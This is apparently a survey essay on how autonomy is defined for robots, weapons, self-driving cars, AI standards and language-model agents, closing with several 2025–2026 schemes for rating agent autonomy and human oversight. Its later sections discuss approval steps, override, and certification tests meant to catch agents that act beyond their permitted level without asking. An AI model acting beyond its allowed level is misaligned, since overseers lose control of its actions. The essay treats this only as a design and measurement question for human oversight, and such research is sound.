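Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, divided autonomy into several forms instead of separating it from automation. They started from two conflicting studies, one finding that people trust a robot more when its autonomy increases and the other that they trust it less. They suggest that both findings can be right, because the first study seems to have varied how much a human intervened and the second how capable the robot's thinking was.

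Kim and colleagues examined 500 papers on human-robot interaction. Nearly half, 238, used autonomy only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those defined autonomy by how little a human operator was involved. From these papers and from work on human autonomy in philosophy, psychology and other fields, they built a taxonomy of six forms. The ratings for the fire-search robot were made for this example, not taken from their work.

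| Form | What it measures | Papers | Fire-search robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little the operator is involved while the robot runs | 178 | High on mapped ground, low at the edge of the unmapped area |
| Intentional | How far the robot acts towards a goal that it represents internally | 3 | High: it plans detours in order to keep searching |
| Shared | How far human and robot are both purposefully involved | 49 | Low for most of the mission, higher when they choose an entrance |
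| Non-deterministic | How far designers left its behavior open before it started | 18 | Medium: they fixed the battery rule but not the routes |
| Cognitive | How far it perceives, reasons, decides and learns | 34 | Medium: it detects hot spots but doesn't decide which are fires |
| Physical | How far it takes physical action, including its freedom to move and its energy supply | 4 | Medium: it drives freely, within a boundary and the limits of its battery |

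Rating each form of autonomy separately distinguishes changes that a single scale would combine. A bigger battery would increase only the robot's physical autonomy. Better fire-recognition software would increase its cognitive autonomy, even if the operator still approved every entry.

Distinguishing operational from intentional autonomy also allows for cases that a zero-sum scale excludes. In a drone swarm, the operator may be heavily involved while the drones pursue the goals of their own task. A robot that wanders at random has no operator and no goal, so it has high operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy.

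The six forms are not fully independent, since shared autonomy combines operational and intentional autonomy. Non-deterministic autonomy is the hardest to measure. Kim and colleagues consider counting the conditional statements in a robot's code or the variety of places where it can work, but they note that the program would still determine what the robot did in any given situation. They also don't combine the forms to judge whether a machine could be a teammate, so anyone who needs that answer still has to decide which forms matter for the job.

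### Can the line hold?

The line between automation and autonomy is hard to draw because it shifts over time. The National Academies' glossary quotes Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 remark that what people consider automation will "change with time". O'Neill and colleagues accept this. They describe the difference as a matter of degree and expect it to become clearer as agents improve. A fixed cut-off on a published scale also lets later reviewers repeat the classification even if the names for the machines change, though it can't show that the cut-off marks a real boundary.

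Predictability is another candidate for a real boundary between automation and autonomy. *Although Autonomous Cars Are Not Yet Manufactured, Their Acceptance Already Is* adopts Peter Hancock's proposal that automation is deterministic and autonomy is not. It adds that a car that needs monitoring is not autonomous, and that even one that didn't would not be autonomous, because its passengers choose the destination. Lyons and colleagues instead regard all machines as deterministic and algorithmic, and infer that the distinction lies "in the eye of the human beholder".

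This concession leads to the objection that "teammate" describes people's perceptions more than the machine. Kim and colleagues report an experiment in which people rated a robot as more autonomous and intelligent when it looked more human and came with a story about itself instead of just a manual, although neither feature improves a robot's ability to find a fire.

Teaming researchers have largely accepted the point and study how people perceive agents. *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (Wynne and Lyons, 2018) analyzes how people come to see an agent as a teammate. Lyons and colleagues also distinguish social response from autonomy. People can feel affection for a robotic toy seal that has no autonomy, and a warehouse cart can choose its own goals without any social relationship. In their view, perception matters because it changes how people cooperate.

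That is a good reason to study perception, but not to define autonomy by it. If the fire-search robot's operator came to see it as a trusted colleague, the operator might stop checking the entrances it proposed, even though the robot's judgment had not improved. O'Neill and colleagues' definition has the same problem, because it requires the humans to recognize the agent as a team member. In practice, their review scored an agent's level of autonomy from its published description, so it measured the design and assumed that people would perceive the agent accordingly. That assumption may be wrong. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate and often find working with it less meaningful than working with a person.

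It is also uncertain whether concepts from human teams apply to machines. Lyons and colleagues expect shared goals, shared mental models and communication to matter in both kinds of team. In O'Neill's review, all-human teams almost always outperformed teams that included an agent. Members of the all-human teams gave more status updates and had to repeat fewer requests. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, another 2026 review, reports that mixed teams scored significantly lower on coordinated awareness of a situation. It attributes this to agents that failed to anticipate what others needed.

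Critics can cite these results to argue that a machine is not the kind of thing that can be a team member. Teaming researchers can reply that the concept evidently applies to machines, since they did the same task and received a worse score. This reply is convincing for communication, because researchers can count unprompted messages from both humans and agents. It is weaker for social bonding, which *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (2023) includes in the meaning of teaming. The fire-search robot has nothing that corresponds to the attachment an operator may feel toward it.

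### Measuring what help adds

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021), in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, define autonomy without any line. They take a robot's behavior potential to be every course of events its software can produce within a time limit, and its success potential to be those that reach the goal. The ratio shows how little the robot has to rely on others:

fulfillment = size of success potential ÷ size of behavior potential.

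A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool can score 1, the maximum, for self-reliance because it always succeeds, but its behavior potential is tiny. Goodrich and colleagues see self-reliance and behavior potential as two attributes of autonomy, and neither marks a point where automation ends. Self-direction does not mark one either, since software that selects goals is still software and they can measure it in the same way.

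Comparing levels of autonomy means comparing the success potentials themselves. One robot has a higher level than another if it succeeds in every case where the other does, and in at least one more. This condition is strict. In a simulation of 50 trials on a grid, one program reached the goal only twice, but a far better program did not have a higher level because it had failed in one of those two trials.

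Under this definition, help from a human can raise a robot's level. Suppose the fire-search robot faces 100 possible situations and finds the fire in time in 60 of them, for a fulfillment of 0.6. With the operator's advice about entrances, it succeeds in the same 60 and in 25 others. Its fulfillment rises to 0.85, and its level rises because the new set of successes contains the old one. But giving advice interrupts the operator's other job, reducing the operator's successes there from 90 in 100 cases to 70. Together, the robot and operator succeed 155 times instead of 150, so the advice helps the team only slightly.

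Measures based on independence lead to the opposite conclusion, because the robot now takes more of the operator's time. The two agree once the robot's level without help is distinguished from its level with help, as Goodrich and colleagues do in their notation. Without this distinction, a robot that succeeded only because someone steered it throughout could rank as highly autonomous.

Their approach lets teaming researchers calculate whether a partnership is worthwhile, which the line between automation and autonomy does not. But it covers only what software and people achieve. A teaming researcher could fairly reply that a pilot who trusts one drone and fears another might treat them differently even if their success potentials are identical, and that this treatment would then change what each drone achieved.

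## Definitions in standards, military policy and law, 2012 to 2026

Goodrich and colleagues could compare robots without deciding which were autonomous, but officials often have to decide, because a rule either applies to a machine or it doesn't. Since 2012, the US military, standards bodies and the European Union have each adopted wording on autonomy, and they disagree about whether a machine with a human supervisor can be autonomous. Depending on the regime, the wording can affect which review a weapon needs, who has to watch the road, or whether a product counts as an AI system.

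### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, whose operators can stop an attack before the weapon does unacceptable damage.

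A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, control when it fires and steer itself to the target. The Phalanx naval gun is therefore autonomous, even though its supervisor has an abort button. The Patriot missile system is semi-autonomous when its operator has to confirm each target.

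The 2012 version called the supervised category "human-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision also removed the word "human" before "operator" in the main definition. The change has little effect on the meaning, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

A weapon's category helps determine which review it needs. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Some supervised weapons are also exempt, although they still count as autonomous. These include weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment rather than people.

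The 2023 revision extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The outlet also reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had needed the senior review. The review requirement does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that US policy prohibits them.

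The definition of an autonomous weapon is based on what it "can select", while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is based on what it is "intended to only engage". A drone with software for choosing its own targets could meet both definitions if commanders planned to use it only against targets they had picked. Intended use determines whether the drone is exempt from review, because a weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous only if none of its modes is intended to work autonomously. Commanders who later want to use it more freely need specific approval.

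Intended use can also be unclear during an attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends to attack a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is uncertain whether a human still selected the targets. The swarm might have gone from semi-autonomous to autonomous without a software change.

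A 2012 Department of Defense directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version omits that rule but has a more general one. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended, it must end the attack or get further input from them. Both rules resemble the fire-search robot's rule about waiting at the edge of the unmapped area, but the general one restrains a weapon only if someone has set suitable limits.

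Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan reports that the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's operating environment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's 2026 defense bill would spell out this requirement, including a role for operator supervision, but that its passage was uncertain.

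The definitions are also under review. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated June 5, 2026, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and a review every year after that. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in July. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new definition should cover the software that links sensors, targeting decisions and weapons. The concern is reasonable, because a program that chooses targets for many simple missiles may influence an attack more than any single missile does.

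### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation in a standard called J3016. Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, its six levels describe how a human and a machine divide the work. In the 2021 edition, the levels that matter most here are:

- **Level 2:** The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises it and watches the road.
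- **Level 3:** The car does all the driving under certain conditions. The human need not watch the road but must be ready to take over.
- **Level 4:** The car does all the driving under certain conditions and can reach a safe state without human help if something goes wrong.

Level 5 removes the restriction to certain conditions. SAE does not call any of these levels autonomous and advises against the word, partly because people use it for different levels. The word also hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help, in which case SAE would call the vehicle cooperative. SAE also notes that in law, autonomy means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its users.

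SAE uses "supervise" only for what a driver does at levels 1 and 2. A remote worker who advises a stuck driverless car gives "remote assistance", which doesn't make that worker the driver or lower the car's level. This distinction would suit the fire-search robot's operator, who chooses an entrance but doesn't steer.

In 2016, California law defined autonomous technology as having the capability to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber tested cars in San Francisco without a permit that year, arguing that they weren't autonomous because a person had to monitor them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which was concerned with the technology that Uber was testing, disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. California later tied its testing permits to SAE levels 3 to 5.

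Critics of J3016 object that its levels assume a human who can take over. In a 2019 critique of level 3, Inagaki and Sheridan pointed out that a driver may not respond properly to a request to intervene, so a definition that relies on that response is incomplete. Endsley and Kiris's experiment gives some reason for concern, since people who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions after it failed.

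SAE partly answers this in the standard itself. Levels 4 and 5 don't rely on anyone to take over. At level 3, SAE distinguishes watching the road from being receptive to a warning, much as people can respond to a fire alarm without watching it. The 2021 edition also describes a failure mitigation strategy, in which a car stops by itself if its user doesn't respond for a long time. SAE presents the levels as descriptions of what each party is supposed to do and doesn't guarantee that people will do it.

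This answers the objection for levels 4 and 5 but not fully for level 3, because SAE calls for a "timely" request without setting a number of seconds. Regulators can set one. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts a maneuver to stop safely. Only experiments can show whether 10 seconds is enough for someone who has been reading.

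### Two international vocabularies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two definitions of autonomy that give different results for supervised machines. ISO 8373, its 2021 vocabulary for robotics, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". According to a note in the standard, people can evaluate a machine's degree of autonomy by the quality of its decisions and its independence from humans. Engineers had earlier tried to measure two similar properties, competence and independence, in unmanned vehicles.

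By this definition, a robot is no less autonomous when an operator watches it without intervening. The fire-search robot is autonomous when it drives home on a low battery, because it acts on its current state without intervention. It is less autonomous in entering the unmapped area, because that task includes an answer from the operator.

ISO 8373 requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy" and classifies a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device". By this standard, a bomb-disposal machine that only follows a joystick isn't a robot, although most people would call it one.

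ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 vocabulary for AI, defines autonomy much more strictly. An autonomous system must be able to change its goal or its intended domain of use "without external intervention, control or oversight". A system constrained by such intervention, control or oversight is heteronomous, a class that includes almost everything engineers usually call autonomous.

The AI vocabulary ranks heteronomous systems by level of automation. A system with "full automation" can perform its entire mission without outside intervention, but it isn't autonomous if it can't change the mission's goal or where it is meant to work. The fire-search robot is one level lower, at "high automation", because it does only parts of its mission alone. The classification doesn't impose a legal duty by itself, but if a contract or regulation adopted the definition, almost no supervised machine would count as autonomous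 under it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates a machine-based system only if, among other things, it is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory introduction, explains this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention, though the Act sets no minimum level.

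In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission excluded systems designed to work only with full manual human involvement. A program that needs a person to type in the data can still have enough autonomy if it produces its output by itself. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show that the Commission requires little autonomy. A program that only recommends a course of action can have enough, although O'Neill and colleagues' cut-off would exclude it from research on autonomous teammates.

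The autonomy requirement alone therefore excludes few products. The Act also requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A simple thermostat switches the heating on without human help, but it would probably fail this second requirement because it follows a fixed rule that a person wrote. The fire-search robot would meet it if it had learned to recognize hot spots from examples. If the robot only marked every point above a set temperature, the case that it infers would be much weaker and would depend on the rest of its software.

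The Act also covers supervised systems, and it makes supervision compulsory for high-risk ones. Their designers must let people oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the level of autonomy. High-risk uses include setting priorities for sending out firefighters. The fire-search robot leaves that decision to its operator, but a version that ranked fires for the crew could count as high-risk. The Act doesn't cover weapons used only for military purposes, however autonomous they are.

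### The fire-search robot under the five texts

The table classifies the robot as it normally operates, with a working radio link and an operator who approves each entry into the unmapped area.

| Text | Fire-search robot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Undefined | The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms. |
| SAE J3016 | Undefined | The standard covers road vehicles and avoids the word "autonomous". |
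| ISO 8373 | Autonomous to a degree | It takes detours and returns to base without human intervention. |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Not autonomous | It can't change its goal or its intended domain of use. |
| EU AI Act | Autonomous to some level | It acts with some independence, though it must also infer to be an AI system. |

Under the Directive, if "engage targets" were replaced with the robot's own tasks, the robot would be operator-supervised and autonomous when taking detours, because it acts first and the operator can override it. It would be semi-autonomous at the edge of the unmapped area, where the operator selects the entrance.

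### Supervision as part of autonomy or its opposite

The sharpest conflict is between the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 and ISO/IEC 22989, an AI vocabulary standard. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even when someone is supervising it, while the standard classes a system that works under oversight as heteronomous. The Phalanx gun, which has an abort button, is therefore autonomous under the directive but not under the standard.

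The definitions disagree partly because they cover different tasks. The Department's definition covers selecting and engaging targets, which the Phalanx does by itself, while the one in ISO/IEC 22989 covers changing the goal, which the Phalanx can't do. Removing the supervisor would therefore not make the gun autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989, because it still couldn't decide to defend a different ship.

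The AI vocabulary is also ambiguous about supervision. "Capable of" changing a goal without oversight could describe an ability that a system keeps even while someone supervises it. If a future robot could choose new missions but its operator reviewed every choice, it would have the ability that the definition of autonomy requires while working under the constraint that makes a system heteronomous. Both definitions could apply to it, much as a capable drone whose planned use is restricted could meet two definitions in the Directive.

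Each definition suits its purpose. A military department that wants to review risky weapons needs a definition that covers them before anything goes wrong, and an abort button is weak protection if the operator has only seconds to use it. In a general AI vocabulary, it is useful to distinguish ordinary automation from a system that could set itself a new goal. But a definition written for one purpose can undermine another. If the Department adopted the AI vocabulary's definition, the Phalanx and every other weapon that can't change its own goal would no longer count as autonomous, so they would no longer require senior review.

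The same choice affects international negotiations. Countries have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. In UN talks in 2018, China proposed that one basic characteristic of such weapons is that nobody can terminate them once they have started. A treaty that banned only weapons with that characteristic would leave operator-supervised weapons legal, including those whose operators have too little time to intervene.

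## Autonomy of language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Standards and laws usually classify a machine by what it is built to do. That is difficult for the software agents that companies and researchers began to build from large language models around 2023. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Other software turns the model into an agent by letting it use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, read the results and choose its next step. The same agent can do many jobs, and a single setting may determine whether it asks its user before acting.

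Developers and researchers don't agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the language model directs its own processes and use of tools. A program that completes a task by following a fixed script fits OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The paper also cites a study in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

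*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that many researchers use an older test from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. By this test, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. The test is hard to apply to a language model because the model learned most of what it knows before deployment, but no designer wrote that knowledge in by hand. The test also leaves out the user, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that asks the user before every step from one that never asks.

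A hypothetical coding agent shows how newer definitions differ. An online shop has charged some customers twice, and its programmer asks the agent to fix the software. The agent finds the fault, edits the files, runs tests and saves its work with version control, which lets the programmer restore earlier versions. It does this without asking, but needs the programmer's approval to publish the fix on the live website. The programmer can interrupt it or take over at any time.

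### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any part. |
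| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when something blocks it or an action needs approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its log or switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels of autonomy to show that the level is a design decision. The agent's model, tools, computer and assignment stay the same, and only how it interacts with the user changes. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can have high autonomy at a simple job. The user may also be another agent, such as a chatbot that passes a health question to a medical program.

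Some researchers separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

This definition separates an agent's skill from its freedom, which many earlier scales confused. But the five levels still combine when the agent turns to the user with what the user can do to the agent. The coding agent stops only when something blocks it or it needs approval, as at level 4. Its programmer can also take over at any time, which Feng and colleagues describe at level 2 and say may be impossible at level 3. Level 4 fits better if the rating depends on how much the agent needs its user, but the user has more control than that level suggests.

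### Levels borrowed from driving

Other researchers started from self-driving cars. An earlier paper on legal liability, *Levels of Autonomy*, proposed a taxonomy for AI agents and used the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as its case study. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapted the six levels of SAE J3016. At its level 2, an agent performs a range of tasks while the person it works for stays ready to take control. At level 3, it does most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions. At level 4, it can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it needs no oversight.

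The coding agent is at level 3 because publishing is a critical decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the same rating to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it had tools. They put Waymo's driverless cars at level 4 and the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2.

Their rating of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is harder to accept. AlphaGo chooses every move itself, but they put it at level 3 because people start and end its games and handle technical faults. If the task were only to choose moves, it would be at level 5. Johnson and colleagues had found the same problem in the Urban Challenge, where a car's autonomy depended on how much of the course an observer counted as the task.

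Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction or control, but several of their levels describe supervision. If a programmer insists on watching every step of a repair that the agent could complete alone, the agent has the capacity of level 4 but works under the conditions of level 2.

They rate three other properties separately: the complexity of an agent's goals, the generality of its skills, and its efficacy, meaning how much it can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. They give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same autonomy rating, but rate AlphaGo's efficacy 1 and Claude's 3, because AlphaGo can affect only a game. Separating efficacy from autonomy is useful to a regulator who cares about harm. The efficacy scale is less suited to software that acts directly on other software. It distinguishes between simulated, physical,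 and mediated environments, where "mediated" means that the agent affects the world only through people. The coding agent would affect real customers as soon as it published, without going through a person or moving a physical object. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, published in *Nature* in August 2026, presents a framework with the same four dimensions.

### Knowing when to hand back control

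*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also expands on the driving levels, but makes level 3 depend on the agent's judgment of its own limits. At level 2, an agent works alone on well-defined parts of a task. At level 3, it can also decide when to return control to a human. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At level 4, an agent works continuously within constraints, and a human can override it.

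A rule makes the coding agent always stop before publishing, so stopping there doesn't raise it above level 2. It would reach level 3 if it could recognize, for example, that the double charges came from a bank's system it didn't understand, and hand the problem back. A programmer who sees only a request for help can't easily tell whether a fixed rule or the agent's own judgment prompted it.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) applied Mirsky's levels to agents that ran for two weeks with their own email accounts, file storage and access to a command line. Scheduled jobs and check-ins every 30 minutes let the agents act without a new message from anyone, but the agents rarely used either to make progress on a goal. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously.

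Shapira and colleagues put the agents at level 2 because they didn't reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence. Frequent questions are poor evidence of level 3, since an agent that asks about everything will stop at the hard cases without recognizing that they are hard. Software bugs may have contributed to the agents' passivity, since scheduled jobs often failed to start. But after fixing the setup, Shapira and colleagues did not see more initiative unless a human explicitly asked for it.

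### The most complex work an agent can finish

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, return to competence. They measure autonomy as the most complex work that an agent completes from start to finish at an acceptable rate of success:

autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}.

Here k is the complexity of a task, SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that complexity, and H is the lowest success rate the user will accept. Complexity is the number of basic steps in a task. To count them, Wang and colleagues took records of agents at work and grouped low-level actions, such as mouse clicks, into meaningful steps, such as changing the layout of a slide.

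Suppose the coding agent completes 96% of two-step jobs, 91% of four-step jobs, 83% of six-step jobs and 64% of eight-step jobs. Its autonomy is 6 if the programmer requires an 80% success rate but 4 if the programmer requires 90%, although the agent hasn't changed. Knowing this, the programmer can divide an eight-step job into smaller ones that the agent is more likely to finish.

Beernaert and colleagues lacked such a measure and had to assign task complexity by judgment. Counting steps has a weakness too, because steps differ in difficulty. Renaming a function in eight files may take eight steps and little thought, while finding a fault that appears once in a thousand orders may be a single step. To check their scale, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare tasks from neighboring levels. It judged the task with more steps to be more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, so the count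 is a fair guide on average but often wrong for a particular pair.

The formula also uses the highest level the agent passes, even if the agent fails an easier one. An agent that completed 83% of six-step jobs but only 70% of four-step jobs would still score 6. A stricter version would require the agent to pass every level up to its score.

### Capability, permission and reach

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses one five-level scale for what an agent can do and another for what a company allows it to do. The paper, from ExxonMobil, compares an agent to an employee who is able to do a task but still needs a manager's approval. Assessors first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy the company may allow. They then assess the risk at that level and, if necessary, lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable.

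ExxonMobil's agent for repairing gaps in drilling data has a higher rating for capability than for permission. Its capability is level 4 because it can plan a whole job from a general request to find and fix gaps. Its component agents are each at level 3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the combined system because the planning comes from the way the components work together. The company allows it only level 3, under human supervision, because a faulty repair could corrupt other data. A second system, which advises oil-field engineers, has capability level 3 and permission level 2, so it may recommend actions but not take them.

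Separating capability from permission restores the earlier distinction between possible and permitted actions, but with two ratings instead of a list. The rule that capability limits permission is more doubtful. A simple spam filter recognizes patterns, which is capability level 1, so the rule limits it to permission level 1, where a human has to call it each time. Yet people sensibly let spam filters run unattended for years, because the job is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, but their table of maximum levels doesn't include this exception.

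Their permission level 3 also covers very different arrangements. It requires human approval of an agent's actions, a way to reverse them, or some other way to limit the damage. An agent that asks for approval before every change can therefore be at the same level as one that never asks, as long as someone can undo the second agent's work.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep reversibility out of autonomy. They treat it as a property of the action, since a payment is equally hard to undo whoever approved it. They adapt the five user roles to measure autonomy, and add five levels of agency to measure how far an agent's actions reach:

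1. It works only with the text or data it receives.
2. It uses safe tools on its own system.
3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes outside changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts.
5. It makes outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

Feng and colleagues presented autonomy and agency as independent. Safin and Balta argue that designers have to choose them together, because an agent with more autonomy gives humans fewer chances to correct its errors. Suppose 4 of every 200 repairs by the coding agent are harmful, and the programmer catches 3 of them when reviewing repairs for approval. Removing the approval step would increase the number of harmful repairs that reach customers from one to four. The shop could compensate by limiting the agent's reach, for example by having it publish to a test site first.

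### One coding agent under six definitions

The table rates the coding agent as described and after each of two separate changes. In the first, the programmer gives it standing permission to publish but can still interrupt it. In the second, the agent still needs approval, but a stronger model lets it complete jobs of up to nine steps at the required success rate. The stronger model is no better at recognizing its own limits.

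| What the definition rates | As described | Standing permission | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's role | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Independence, on adapted driving levels | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Knowing when to hand back control | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Most complex reliable work | 6 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Capability and permission | Capability 4, permission 3 | Capability 4, permission 4 | Capability 4, permission 3 |
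| User's role and reach | Autonomy 4, agency 5 | Autonomy 5, agency 5 | Autonomy 4, agency 5 |

The definitions in the first and last rows use the same five roles but differ on standing permission. Feng and colleagues give the user of a level 5 agent no means of involvement except an emergency switch, while Safin and Balta describe a user who monitors the agent and can intervene. Nahavandi had differed from Scharre and Horowitz in the same way over whether a weapon is fully autonomous when its supervisor could interrupt it but chooses not to.

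Standing permission also exposes a problem in Mirsky's scale. The agent now works continuously while a human can override it, which resembles level 4. But each level is supposed to build on the one below, and the agent still can't tell when to hand back control, so the table keeps it at level 2. Rating it at level 4 because its user trusted it would imply judgment it doesn't have.

The definitions conflict most over a third change, in which the agent learns to recognize repairs that are beyond it and starts to consult the programmer about them. The agent would rise from level 2 to level 3 on Mirsky's scale. On the user-role scale, it would fall from level 4 to level 3 if the programmer became a regular consultant. Its score on the measure used by Wang and colleagues might stay the same or fall, because a job that the agent hands back does not count as completed alone. The change would probably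 make the agent safer to use, so a manager who rewarded higher autonomy would need to know which definition the score came from.

The fire-search robot would get similar ratings on most of these scales. Its operator is an approver at the edge of the unmapped area, where the robot stops because of a rule rather than a judgment about its limits. Its reach is harder to rate, because Safin and Balta's levels cover data and records, not driving into a burning building.

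### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* that agents be rated by reading their code, because watching each one at work is impractical when there are thousands to rate. Reading the code is also cheaper and avoids the risk of running the agent. They tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent ask for human input after every step, run until someone tells it to stop, or never ask.

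Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The first two describe the agent's possible impact, and the other three describe oversight. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect).

| Attribute | What earns the higher rating | Lower, middle, higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
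| Actions | It can run any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | It can reach the internet and the computer it runs on | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Exchanges between its agents have no set end | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | It never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | It keeps no logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

Agreement across all the attributes was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. It was weakest for actions, perhaps the most important attribute for judging possible harm. This may be partly because kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as eight of the ten did here. Developers can also add their own tools to AutoGen, and these are hard for a rater to find and assess.

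Including observability in a rating of autonomy has the same problem as the ten-level scale of 1978, because switching off the coding agent's log would raise its rating without changing what it did.

Reading code can establish that an approval step exists, but not how people use it. Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy depends on how user and agent actually interact, which code doesn't show. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. In some applications, only one component consults a human, and the others run without supervision.

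"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes an assisted evaluation, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a required success rate, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, advice in the one after, and more help in each later round until it does. Suppose the requirement is 80%, and a coding agent succeeds at 62% of the tasks alone, 74% with approvals and 85% with advice. The evaluation would put it at level 3, where the user is a consultant.

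This procedure measures how much help the agent needs, so the result depends on the agent's ability, which Feng and colleagues meant their definition to exclude. With easier tasks, the same agent might pass without help and rate as level 5, even though its design hadn't changed and its user could still take over.

Feng and colleagues want an outside body to issue autonomy certificates based on such tests. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and a developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or environment. The tests would need to include tempting opportunities to act without asking, because how much help an agent needs doesn't show whether it will stay within its certified level.

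### Watching how people use an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of turns in ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

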